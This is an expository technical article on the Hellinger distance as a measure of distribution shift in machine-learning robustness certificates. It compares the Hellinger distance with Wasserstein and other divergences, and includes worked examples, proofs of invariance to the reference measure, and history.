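# Hellinger distance as a measure of distribution shift, compared with Wasserstein distance and other divergences in robustness certificates

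## What a guarantee under distribution shift states

The Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In machine learning, it can be used to prove a limit on how badly a model can perform when the data it is used on differ from the data its developers tested it on. This difference is called distribution shift, and the proved limit is called a robustness certificate. Other measures can also be used for this, chiefly the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

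Distribution shifts are common. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li et al., 2022) gives the example of driving systems that are trained on data from the northern hemisphere and might then fail in a desert or in unfamiliar weather.

P is the distribution behind the test data, which gives the probability of each pair of an input x and its correct label y. Q is the distribution of the data the model receives in use. A loss ℓ is a number that scores one answer. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The average loss over P is written E_P[ℓ], and for the 0-1 loss it is the error rate under P.

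Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs from P, and is a black box to its users, who can query it but know nothing about its internals. Its 0-1 loss under P has mean 0.05 and variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Without some restriction on Q, there is no useful bound on its error under Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which would make the error 100%.

### Guarantees that stop at the test distribution

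Most guarantees in machine learning concern a different gap, the one between a finite test sample and P itself. If the classifier made 5% errors on n fresh test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives

true error under P ≤ 0.05 + √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

except with probability β. For β = 0.05 and n = 1,000 the limit is 8.9%. With 10,000 examples it falls to 6.2%, and enough data from P brings it as close to 5% as anyone likes.

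In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) prove a more elaborate guarantee of this type for judges, language models that read a prompt and another model's response and classify the pair as safe or unsafe. They adapt an existing judge to new safety data by changing its weights very slightly, then compress that change into as few bits as possible. A change that takes k bits to write down is one of at most 2^k candidates, which limits the chance that it fits the training data by luck. The penalty in the bound therefore depends on the number of bits per training example, and developers do not need to hold back any data for validation.

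The bounds range from loose to very tight. With about 300,000 examples from the BeaverTails benchmark, one judge with 8 billion parameters had a test error of 16.2% and a certified error of at most 16.9%. With 792 examples from Egida, the same model had a test error of 15.8% and a certified error of at most 36%. A standard adaptation method with far more bits gave lower test errors, but its certified bound was 100% in every case. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

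All of these certificates hold only for the sampled distribution, which is defined by the prompts, the generating model, its system prompt and its decoding settings. That distribution can be adversarial, as with Egida, which consists of jailbreak attempts. Lamb and colleagues state that changing any of these ingredients is a distribution shift and beyond the scope of their work. They propose recomputing the bound, which for a fixed judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Until someone collects and labels that sample, the judge with the 16.9% certificate has no certified error on the new data, no matter how many more examples are drawn from the old distribution.

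### The form of a certificate

A certificate under distribution shift has to cover distributions that nobody has sampled yet. The approach comes from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that perform well even under the worst plausible distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The set of distributions to guard against is called the ambiguity set, or often the uncertainty set in machine-learning papers. Scarf's set contained every distribution with the given mean and variance. Such sets are wide because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and more data do not rule out the implausible ones. From about 2013, researchers turned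 to sets that contain every distribution within an adjustable radius ρ of a chosen centre.

With P as the centre, and d standing for whichever distance one has picked, a certificate reads:

for every Q with d(P, Q) ≤ ρ, E_Q[ℓ] ≤ C(ρ, P).

The bound C on the right-hand side depends on the radius and on the model's behaviour under P, but not on Q, so a developer can calculate it before deployment without data from the new environment. C has to hold for the worst Q in the ball, and the Q encountered in deployment is usually milder, so a certificate of 30% is not a forecast that the error will be 30%.

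The smallest C for which the statement is true is the worst-case risk, the highest expected loss under any Q in the ball. Published bounds may be larger, because the worst-case risk can be hard to compute exactly. Weber and colleagues ask that a bound at least be "faithful", meaning that C shrinks to E_P[ℓ] as ρ goes to zero. Because they know P only through test examples, they replace the mean and variance of the loss with estimates plus a safety margin. In their experiments, the resulting certificates hold with 99% probability.

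A certificate is an if-then statement, so showing that the real Q lies within ρ of P requires separate evidence. The choice of d determines which kinds of change count as small.

### Densities and absolute continuity

Many distances between distributions, including the Hellinger distance, compare P and Q through their densities p and q. A density is probability per unit of a reference measure μ.

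In the discrete case, μ is the counting measure, so the density of a class is its probability. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, so p = 0.001 for that class. If the true rate rises to 5% in January, then q = 0.05 and the ratio q/p is 50. For healthy patients the ratio is 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95.

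For a continuous quantity, μ is usually length, area or volume. Suppose the brightness of an image is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P. Any exact brightness has probability zero, but the density relative to length is 1 everywhere on that interval. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 2 under Q, the density is 1/2 on that interval.

Length does not always work as a reference measure. If a faulty camera returns a completely black frame one time in ten, the single value 0 has 10% of the probability. No density relative to length can express that, because a single value has no length. Absolute continuity rules out such cases. A distribution ν is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, written ν ≪ μ, if ν gives zero to every set to which μ gives zero. A suitable μ exists for any two distributions P and Q because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, the sum P + Q always works.

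Requiring Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P is much stronger. It means that anything with zero probability in testing also has zero probability in use. The brightness example fails this requirement because half of Q's probability lies between 1 and 2, where P has none. The ratio q/p would involve division by zero there, and no amount of testing under P gives information about how the classifier behaves on those images. Lipton and colleagues note that, for discrete labels, the requirement amounts to having examples of every class in the training data.

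A shift can be harmful even if it is absolutely continuous with respect to P. If the classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong under P, then conditioning P on those inputs produces such a shift, with a density ratio of 20 on those inputs and 0 on the rest.

The f-divergences are measures built on the ratio q/p, and they include the Hellinger distance. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues shows that some of them allow only absolutely continuous shifts, while others do so only if that restriction is added as a separate condition. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the restriction to f-divergences in general, which is too broad.

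### Four kinds of shift

**Label shift** is a change in how often each class occurs while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) uses the example of an epidemic, in which a larger share of the people tested have the disease but its symptoms have not changed. A fixed classifier's error rate within each class also stays the same, but its overall error can change. Suppose that the 5% error comes from a common class, 90% of the test data, with an error of 2%, and a rare class with an error of 32%. If the rare class grows to half of all cases, the overall error rises to 17%. Lipton and colleagues exclude brand-new classes from label shift, while Weber and colleagues include them.

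**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs while the labelling rule stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work on causality, choose between covariate shift and label shift by the direction of cause. Label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, suppose a pneumonia detector's only input is whether the patient coughs. During an outbreak, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises, so the labelling rule has changed and covariate shift is the wrong model, while label shift fits well. Under concept shift, the distribution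 of inputs stays the same and the labelling rule itself changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also treats this case, and lets the label at a given x be random, which allows for label noise and hidden causes. A certificate whose ball contains joint distributions of x and y covers all of these changes at once, provided the total shift stays within ρ.

**Contamination** means that a small share of the data comes from a new source. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution. In the worst case, the classifier with 5% error under P gets every example from R wrong. Its error under Q is therefore at most 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95% when ε = 1%, and at most 14.5% when ε = 10%. This bound is a certificate with radius ε, and it requires only the classifier's error under P and a loss that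 never exceeds 1.

Weber and colleagues built a difficult R for one of their tests. In their training images of handwritten digits, 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and the classifier has to tell the two groups apart. It learns to use colour and classifies all of these images correctly. They then mixed in digits with the colours swapped, which it misclassifies. Swapped images have zero probability under P, so the two sources do not overlap. This contamination is also a covariate shift, since the shape of a digit still determines its label. A shift can be both because covariate shift specifies what stays the same, while contamination specifies how much of the data changes.

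**Translation** moves every input slightly, from x to x + δ, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration. Weber and colleagues used it to compare their certificate with ones based on the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that inputs under P are always whole numbers and the drift adds 0.01 to each. No input under Q then occurs under P, so the 5% test error puts no limit on the new error of a black box, which could behave in any way on those inputs. Certifying this case requires knowing something about the model itself, for instance that its output cannot change quickly. If P instead spreads its inputs smoothly over a range much wider than δ, the densities before and after the move nearly coincide, and the test error is informative again.

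Aolaritei and colleagues combine global perturbations, such as contamination, which moves a few points any distance, with local ones, such as translation, which moves all points a short distance, in one ambiguity set with two parameters. A distribution Q belongs to the set if the data of P and Q can be paired so that at most a share ρ of the pairs lie more than ε apart. They show that these are exactly the distributions obtained from P by first moving each point by up to ε and then replacing up to a share ρ of the points with anything.

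The ambiguity set can be applied to conformal prediction, a method that returns several possible answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them. The method scores held-out examples by how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer, and for 90% coverage it uses the 90th percentile of the scores as a cutoff. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses the same ambiguity set for safe planning, shows how each parameter changes the cutoff. With ρ = 2%, the percentile rises from 90 to 92. The cutoff is then raised by a margin equal to the largest change in score that a movement of ε can cause. The rise in percentile is therefore the same for every model, while the margin depends on how sharply the score reacts to small changes in the input.

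### Populations and single inputs

All the certificates so far bound an average over a population, so they give no guarantee for an individual patient or image. The classifier with 5% error has a certified error of 14.5% under contamination, but the errors may all fall on one small group.

Another line of research certifies single inputs by proving that the classifier gives the same answer at every x′ within a distance r of a given input x. A common method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and uses the average answer. The adversary may choose the worst x′ for that particular x. The certificate does not establish that the answer at x is correct, and it does not cover inputs farther away than r.

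Single-input certificates can also give a guarantee under distribution shift when the shift is a translation. Suppose that on 80% of the data from P the classifier is correct and has a single-input certificate of radius r. Then its error is at most 20% under any shift that moves no input farther than r and doesn't change the labels. Single-input certificates give no such bound for label shift. If pneumonia goes from 0.1% of patients to 5%, the X-rays of sick patients look the same as before, and a certificate that protects each X-ray against small changes doesn't limit the new error rate.

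## The Hellinger distance and how to compute it

Let p and q be the densities of P and Q relative to a reference measure μ. The Hellinger distance H comes from the formula

H²(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dμ.

At each outcome, one subtracts the square root of one density from the square root of the other and squares the difference. The integral adds up these squares over all outcomes (for discrete outcomes it is a sum), and H is the square root of half the total. Every valid choice of μ gives the same H.

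Multiplying out the square gives p + q − 2√(pq). Since p and q each integrate to 1,

H² = ½ (1 + 1 − 2 ∫ √(pq) dμ) = 1 − ∫ √(pq) dμ.

The remaining integral, A = ∫ √(pq) dμ, is the affinity, also called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It measures the overlap between p and q, because only outcomes where both are positive contribute to it. It is usually easier to compute A first and then H = √(1 − A).

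Some definitions omit the ½. Gibbs and Su (2002) leave it out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten ways to compare distributions, so their distance runs from 0 to √2. They note that some textbooks include the factor and that others use the name "Hellinger distance" for the square. *Minimum Distance Estimation of Milky Way Model Parameters and Related Inference* (2013), an astronomy paper, uses the square without the ½, so its maximum is 2. Dividing an unnormalised distance by √2 gives H.

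Mixing up the conventions can make a certificate look stronger than it is. If 1% of the data comes from a new source that does not overlap with P, then H is 0.071 with the factor of ½ and 0.100 without it, and the squared distances are 0.005 and 0.010. Someone who mistakes an unnormalised radius of 0.1 for a normalised one will think the certificate covers 2% of such contamination, when it covers only 1%.

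### Distributions as directions

The square roots in the formula let us plot coins as points on a circle. A coin that lands heads with probability a is plotted at (√a, √(1 − a)). The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the point lies on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The possible coins fill a quarter of this circle, with the fair coin in the middle, at 45°, and the coins that always land heads or always land tails at the two ends.

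With K outcomes, the square roots of a distribution's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in K dimensions. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) calls this map the "square-root embedding". For a continuous distribution with density p, Weber and colleagues treat √p as a vector of length 1 in an infinite-dimensional space of functions, and their certificate starts from this representation.

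The affinity A is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Since both vectors have length 1, A equals the cosine of the angle θ between them. No coordinate is negative, so θ lies between 0° and 90°. By the same expansion as before, the squared distance between the tips of the two vectors is 2 − 2A, so H is that distance divided by √2.

Measuring along the surface of the sphere instead gives the angle θ, which *Information geometry of diffeomorphism groups* (2024) calls the "spherical Hellinger distance". The arc passes only through probability distributions, while the straight line cuts through the inside of the sphere, where the total probability is below 1. At the midpoint of the straight line, the total is (1 + A)/2, according to a formula in Mielke's *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025).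 This equals one half if P and Q do not overlap.

### Why H is a metric between 0 and 1

The Hellinger distance H is a metric, meaning that it is zero only when P and Q are identical, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality: H(P, Q) ≤ H(P, R) + H(R, Q) for any third distribution R. Straight-line distance has these properties, and H has them too because it is a straight-line distance divided by √2. The KL divergence, a common alternative, is not a metric and can change when P and Q are swapped.

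The triangle inequality lets a developer add distances. If the data at one hospital are within 0.10 of the test distribution, and the data at a second hospital are within 0.05 of those at the first, the second hospital's data are within 0.15 of the test distribution.

The angle between the two vectors is between 0° and 90°, so its cosine lies between 0 and 1, and so does H. H is 0 only if the vectors coincide, which means that P and Q are the same distribution. H is 1 exactly when the affinity, the integral of √(pq), is 0. Since √(pq) is never negative, this happens only if p or q is zero at practically every outcome, so that P and Q do not overlap.

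H is 1 for any two distributions that don't overlap, however far apart they are. For example, it is 1 whether the whole-number inputs drift by 0.01 or by 0.5.

The squared distance H² is not a metric, as Gibbs and Su note, because it violates the triangle inequality. Between a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin, A = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so H² ≈ 0.29 and H ≈ 0.54. The fair coin is equally far from a coin that always lands tails. Between the two extreme coins, H and H² are both 1. The sum of the distances through the fair coin is 1.08 for H, which satisfies the triangle inequality, but only 0.59 for H². The Bhattacharyya distance, −log A, violates the inequality by more, since the sum through the fair coin is 0.69 and the direct distance is infinite.

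### Four shifts with numbers

For two coins with probabilities a and b of heads, the affinity has two terms:

A = √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a fair coin becomes one that lands heads 60% of the time, A = √0.30 + √0.20 ≈ 0.9949 and H ≈ 0.071. For two coins, *Learning tensors from partial binary measurements* (2018) adds the two squared differences without the factor of ½, which gives 0.0101 here instead of H² ≈ 0.0051.

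The Hellinger distance for a change of ten percentage points depends on the starting probability. If an event's probability rises from 0 to 10%, then A = √0.9 and H ≈ 0.227, about three times the distance for a rise from 50% to 60%. The square root function is steepest near zero, so H increases sharply when rare events become more common.

For the second case, suppose that a measurement follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and that its mean moves by δ while the spread stays the same. Multiplying the two densities and taking the square root gives another bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between the two means, but lower by the factor exp(−δ²/8σ²). A full bell curve integrates to 1, so the affinity is exactly that factor:

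H² = 1 − exp(−δ²/8σ²).

A move of one standard deviation gives H² ≈ 0.118 and H ≈ 0.34. At δ = 0.1σ, H is 0.035, and at δ = 4σ it is 0.93. For small moves, H is about 0.35 δ/σ. Only the ratio δ/σ matters, so a one-degree drift could be a large shift for a precise thermometer but negligible for a noisy one.

Weber and colleagues used this formula for translations of an artificial dataset with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in the plane with σ = 1. The inputs as a whole are not Gaussian, but the formula still holds for the joint distribution of inputs and labels because both clouds move by the same δ. Each cloud therefore has the same affinity with its shifted copy, and the overall affinity, which is the average of the two, equals that shared value.

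The third case is contamination. A share c of the data now comes from a new source R, which was ε in Huber's model, and R does not overlap with P. Wherever P has any probability, the new density is q = (1 − c)p, and so √(pq) = √(1 − c) · p. Everywhere else p is zero and nothing is added. The integral is therefore √(1 − c), and

H² = 1 − √(1 − c).

At c = 1% this gives H ≈ 0.071, and at c = 10% it gives 0.227. If R overlaps with P, q exceeds (1 − c)p where they overlap, so the affinity rises and H falls. The formula is therefore an upper bound on H for any R, and a Hellinger ball of radius 0.071 around P contains every distribution obtained by replacing up to 1% of the data.

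Removing data has the same effect on H as adding it, because H is symmetric. If a tenth of the data is removed and the rest is scaled up in proportion, H is again 0.227. An extreme example is a shift that leaves only the inputs a classifier gets wrong. If the classifier has a 5% error under P, the affinity between P and the shifted distribution is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and H is 0.88.

Label shift is the fourth case, and for this H can be computed without knowing anything about the inputs. The densities are p(y)p(x|y) before the shift and q(y)p(x|y) after it. The square root of their product is √(p(y)q(y)) · p(x|y), and integrating over x removes the last factor because it integrates to 1. Only class frequencies remain:

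A = Σ √(p(y) q(y)), summed over the classes y.

In the pneumonia example, where the share of sick patients rises from 0.1% to 5%, A = √(0.001 × 0.05) + √(0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.981, and H ≈ 0.137. For the classifier whose rare class grows from 10% to 50%, H ≈ 0.325. Neither calculation requires any X-rays or a density over images.

Weber and colleagues used this when testing their certificates. They generated 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies of an image dataset and a dataset of reviews, and could calculate the exact H for each. Under covariate shift the labelling rule cancels in the same way, leaving the Hellinger distance between the two input distributions. That distance is much harder to obtain because it depends on densities over all possible images or texts.

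The same formulas can be solved for the size of the shift, which shows what a given radius allows:

| H | A fair coin changes to | A Gaussian mean moves by | Share of non-overlapping new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.0% heads | 0.14σ | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% heads | 0.28σ | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 76.9% heads | 0.57σ | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 87.7% heads | 0.87σ | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% heads | 1.52σ | 43.8% |

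Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the permitted change in the coin's bias and in the Gaussian mean, but quadruples the permitted contamination. A small Hellinger radius therefore limits new data more tightly than it limits modest changes in the frequency of already common outcomes.

### Many independent items

All these distances compare one item from P with one item from Q. If a loss scores a group of items at once, the distance between groups matters instead. For independent items, the density of a group is the product of the densities of its members. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, and the integral then splits into one integral per item, so the affinities multiply. For n independent items with the same per-item distance H,

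Hₙ² = 1 − (1 − H²)ⁿ.

If H = 0.1 per item, the affinity per item is 0.99. Over ten items H is 0.31. Over 100 items the affinity is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, which gives H ≈ 0.80. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.071 away from a fair coin in one flip and 0.63 away in 100 flips, which matches the experience that a slight bias becomes easy to notice only over a long series of flips.

Gibbs and Su also give a simpler upper bound, that the H² of a group is at most the sum of its members' H². For ten items at H = 0.1, the bound on H² is 0.10, close to the exact value of 0.096. For 100 items the bound is 1, which is useless, while the exact value is 0.63.

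A certificate for the average error per item should use the per-item distance, however many items the model processes. It should use the group distance if, for example, the loss is 1 whenever the model makes any mistake in a sequence of 100 independent steps. The distance can then be close to its maximum for the whole sequence even if it is small at each step.

Weber and colleagues apply the rule to pairs because they certify the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If the distributions of positive and negative examples each shift by a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, the squared distance between the original and shifted distributions of pairs is at most ρ²(2 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.1, the radius for pairs is 0.141.

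The rule also applies to the parts of a single input if they are independent. If an image has 10,000 pixels with independent Gaussian noise, and the mean of every pixel shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, each pixel has H ≈ 0.035. The affinity of the whole images is exp(−12.5), about 0.000004, so H is almost 1. The two distributions of images hardly overlap, even though a person would not notice the shift. Neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent, so this calculation does not apply exactly to them.

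### From Hellinger's integral to the distance

In his dissertation of 1907 and a longer thesis of 1909, Ernst Hellinger studied integrals built from the small changes of several functions at once, not probability. The modern notion of a density did not exist yet, so he divided an interval into pieces, computed a sum over them and made the pieces ever finer. As Mielke explains, the affinity has a similar definition, as the lowest total of √(P(group) × Q(group)) that any division of the outcomes into groups gives.

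A coarse division can therefore underestimate H but never overestimate it. For two Gaussians with equal variance and means one standard deviation apart, recording only whether a value lies above or below the midpoint between the means gives probabilities of 69% and 31% under one distribution and the reverse under the other. These probabilities give H ≈ 0.28 instead of the true 0.34.

Andrey Kolmogorov extended the construction to general spaces in 1930 and cited Hellinger. The statistician Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya introduced the Bhattacharyya coefficient and distance in a 1943 paper, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) dates both to that year.

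Shizuo Kakutani defined the distance in 1948 as √(2 − 2A), without the ½. He was studying infinite sequences of independent items, for which the product rule is the natural tool. He proved that if the two distributions at every position give probability zero to the same events, then the two distributions over whole sequences either do so too or do not overlap at all. They do not overlap exactly when the product of the affinities is zero.

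If H is 0.1 at every position, the product of the 1 − H² terms falls to zero as the sequence grows, and the two distributions over infinite sequences do not overlap. If H is 0.1/n at position n, the product converges to about 0.98, and the distributions remain close even over infinite sequences.

In his introduction, Kakutani thanked John von Neumann for suggesting the inner product and pointing out the connection with Hellinger's work. According to Mielke, who found more than 600 papers with "Hellinger distance" in their titles or abstracts, the name has been standard in statistics since the early 1960s. Some authors call the same quantity the Fisher-Rao distance, but Mielke recommends reserving that name for the length of the shortest path that stays inside a chosen family of distributions. This path is usually longer than the straight line. If the family consists of all probability distributions,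 the shortest path is the arc on the sphere.

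## Why the Hellinger distance does not depend on the reference measure

The formula for H contains a reference measure μ, and the densities p and q change whenever μ does. If H changed with them, a radius of 0.1 could represent different amounts of shift depending on whether a developer measures in metres or centimetres. Weber and colleagues state in their definition that H does not depend on μ, but they omit the proof, which takes only a few lines.

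A coin shows the mechanism. The counting measure gives each side a weight of 1. Suppose that someone instead gives heads a weight of 2 and tails a weight of 1. The density of heads then halves, to 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.3 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The affinity is now

2 × √(0.25 × 0.3) + 1 × √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.548 + 0.447 = 0.995,

the same as with the counting measure. Halving both densities halves the square root of their product, and the doubled weight makes up for it.

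### A reference that always works

The sum P + Q is always a valid reference measure. Since P and Q are nonnegative, any set with measure zero under P + Q also has measure zero under each of them. Both are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P + Q, so the Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that they have densities relative to it.

The faulty camera returns a completely black frame one time in ten. Its recorded brightness has distribution P, which puts probability 0.1 at 0 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly between 0 and 1. A working camera's brightness has distribution Q, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. P has no density relative to length, but both distributions have densities relative to P + Q. These are p = 1 and q = 0 at 0, and p = 0.9/1.9 and q = 1/1.9 everywhere else. The affinity is √0.9, so H ≈ 0.227, which agrees with the formula for 10% contamination.

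These two densities add up to 1 at every outcome. If a fair coin decides whether to draw from P or from Q, then p is the probability that a given outcome came from P. This probability is 1 for a black frame and about 0.47 for any other frame.

### The proof

Let μ and ν be two σ-finite reference measures, with P and Q absolutely continuous with respect to both. A measure is σ-finite if the space can be split into countably many pieces of finite measure. Length is σ-finite because the number line splits into intervals of length 1. Counting measure on the line is not σ-finite, and the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has no density with respect to it.

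The proof passes from each reference to a third one, λ = μ + ν.

1. Any set to which λ gives zero also has measure zero under μ, so μ has a density r relative to λ. An integral over μ is then an integral over λ with an extra factor of r.
2. Densities multiply along a chain. If p and q are the densities relative to μ, the densities relative to λ are rp and rq. The factor r is the same for both because it depends only on the two references.
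3. The square root of the product is √(rp · rq) = r√(pq).
4. Therefore ∫ √(rp · rq) dλ = ∫ √(pq) r dλ = ∫ √(pq) dμ. The affinity relative to λ equals the affinity relative to μ.
5. The same steps with ν in place of μ show that the affinity relative to ν also equals the one relative to λ.

The affinities relative to μ and ν are therefore equal, and so are the Hellinger distances. The University of Jena's *Solutions to Problem sheet 3* (2021) gives this proof. The equation in step 2 can fail on a set of λ-measure zero, but such a set does not affect an integral with respect to λ.

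A second version of the proof uses a smaller reference measure instead of a larger one. MIT's *Uniqueness of Likelihood Ratios* (2003) compares each reference with P + Q, which is absolutely continuous with respect to every valid reference. This shows that the ratio q/p is the same for every reference, except on a set to which both P and Q assign probability zero.

Every valid reference gives the same H, so one can pick whichever makes the calculation easiest. Under label shift, the distribution of X-rays within each class does not change, so it can serve as the reference for that class. The density of P at an X-ray x with label y is then the class frequency p(y), and the density of Q is q(y), which is why the pneumonia example needed only class frequencies. This works even if X-rays occupy such a thin part of the space of all possible images that they have no density relative to volume.

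### Which measures pass the test

The proof used only the positive homogeneity of √(pq), which means that multiplying both densities by r multiplies the function by r. The functions |p − q| in total variation and p ln(p/q) in the KL divergence have the same property.

Every f-divergence is independent of the reference measure for the same reason. An f-divergence integrates p · f(q/p), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A common factor r in p and q cancels in the ratio q/p and remains in front. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) uses this in its proof for the whole family. The squared Hellinger distance H² is the case f(t) = 1 − √t, where the integrand is p − √(pq).

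Outcomes where one density is zero need separate treatment, because the ratio is then zero or undefined. *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (Cruz, Calmon and Yu, 2026) defines f-divergences with two extra terms for these cases. One is a constant times the probability that P gives to the region where q is zero, and the other is a constant times the probability that Q gives to the region where p is zero. Neither term depends on the reference measure, because probabilities do not. For H² the two constants are 1 and 0.

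Cruz and colleagues also prove that the distribution of the ratio p/q under Q is the same for every reference, and that this distribution determines every f-divergence. Suppose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre under P and between 0 and 2 metres under Q. Under Q, the ratio p/q is 2 for the half of lengths below 1 metre and 0 for the other half. The affinity is the average of √(p/q) under Q, which is ½ × √2 ≈ 0.707 whether lengths are measured in metres or centimetres, so H² ≈ 0.293.

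The squared L2 distance, ∫ (p − q)² dμ, looks much like the Hellinger formula but has no square roots inside the bracket. It fails the test, because multiplying both densities by r multiplies (p − q)² by r². For the two distributions of lengths, changing the unit gives:

| Unit | Density p | Density q, up to the same limit as p | H² | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 1 | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
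| Centimetre | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.293 | 0.005 |
| Kilometre | 1,000 | 500 | 0.293 | 500 |

In metres, the densities differ by 0.5 over the whole range from 0 to 2, so the squared L2 distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In centimetres, they differ by 0.005 over a range of 200, so it is 0.000025 × 200 = 0.005. A certificate with an L2 radius would therefore cover different shifts depending on the unit, unless it also fixed the unit. The problem is less pressing for class frequencies, since counting measure is the obvious reference.

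A second proof that H does not depend on the reference measure uses no densities. It defines the affinity through groups of outcomes, a definition that Mielke traces back to Hellinger's own method and that involves no reference measure. For the two distributions of lengths, two groups are enough. Lengths up to 1 metre contribute √(1 × 0.5) and longer ones contribute √(0 × 0.5) = 0, so the total is again 0.707. Kolmogorov extended this construction from the square root to other concave functions, which also had to be positively homogeneous.

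### Recoding the data

A one-to-one recoding, such as changing from metres to centimetres, is a change of representation that can be reversed exactly. Mielke proves that no such recoding changes H if the recoding and its inverse are both measurable, a technical condition that almost every recoding used in practice meets.

For smooth recodings of continuous data, the reason is again a common factor. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that the recoding multiplies each density by the same quantity, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the recoding stretches or squeezes the space at each point. Suppose that the lengths are the sides of square tiles and that someone records the areas instead. The density of the area u is then 1/(2√u) under P, for areas up to 1 square metre, and 1/(4√u) under Q, for areas up to 4. The affinity is

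∫₀¹ 1/(2√2 · √u) du = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707,

as it was for the sides. The squared L2 distance was 0.5 for the sides and is infinite for the areas, because the difference between the two densities grows too fast near zero.

The recoding does not have to be smooth. A developer could shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, convert the images to another lossless format, or encrypt them all with one key. In each case, H between the test images and the images in use stays the same, so a Hellinger certificate does not need to specify how the data are stored.

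Mielke also reports a 2016 result that the Hellinger geometry is the only Riemannian metric with this invariance, up to a constant factor. Riemannian metrics build distances by adding up the lengths of tiny steps. The result applies to smooth densities on smooth spaces that have no boundary and at least two dimensions, and it fails on a circle. Total variation is also invariant, but it is not a Riemannian metric.

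If a recoding loses information, H can fall but never rise. In the coloured-digit test by Weber and colleagues, swapping the colours produces a distribution of images that does not overlap with the training distribution, so H is 1. If software removes the colour before classification, and the digit shapes have the same distribution as before, H between the distributions of processed images is 0. The classifier's loss depends only on the processed images and their labels, so a certificate can use the distance between the joint distributions of the two. The developer could then certify a much larger shift in the raw images than the raw distance would allow.

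### A ball centred on a sample

H is defined for any pair of distributions because P + Q always works as a reference measure. If one distribution is discrete and the other continuous, H equals 1 because they do not overlap. The continuous distribution gives probability zero to every point, and therefore to the countable set of points where the discrete one puts all its mass.

This matters because a developer never has P itself, only a sample of n test examples. The obvious substitute for P is the empirical distribution, which gives each example a probability of 1/n. If P is continuous, H between P and the empirical distribution is 1, however large n is. A Hellinger ball around the empirical distribution with any radius below 1 therefore contains no continuous distribution, including P.

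Weber and colleagues reject this approach because they say such a ball will in general contain only discrete distributions. That is slightly too strong, since the ball also contains mixtures of the sample with a small continuous part, but the restriction is still severe. If Q gives probability m to the test examples, its affinity with the empirical distribution is at most √m, so Q can lie within Hellinger distance ρ of it only if m is at least (1 − ρ²)². For ρ = 0.1, at least 98% of the data under Q must be exact copies of test examples, which no camera in use would produce.

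The empirical distribution gets closer to the true one when the data have few possible values. If a fair coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 flips, the distance between the two distributions is only 0.014, and it shrinks with more flips. Text lies between coin flips and continuous data, because it is discrete but has an enormous number of possible values. If reviews were spread evenly over a billion possible texts, the empirical distribution of 2,000 different reviews would have an affinity of √(2,000/1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0014 with the true one, and H would be 0.999.

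Weber and colleagues centre the Hellinger ball on the unknown distribution P, so the empirical distribution never appears in the Hellinger distance. They can still estimate the mean and variance of the loss from a sample, however many pixels an image has, because each test example contributes a single bounded loss.

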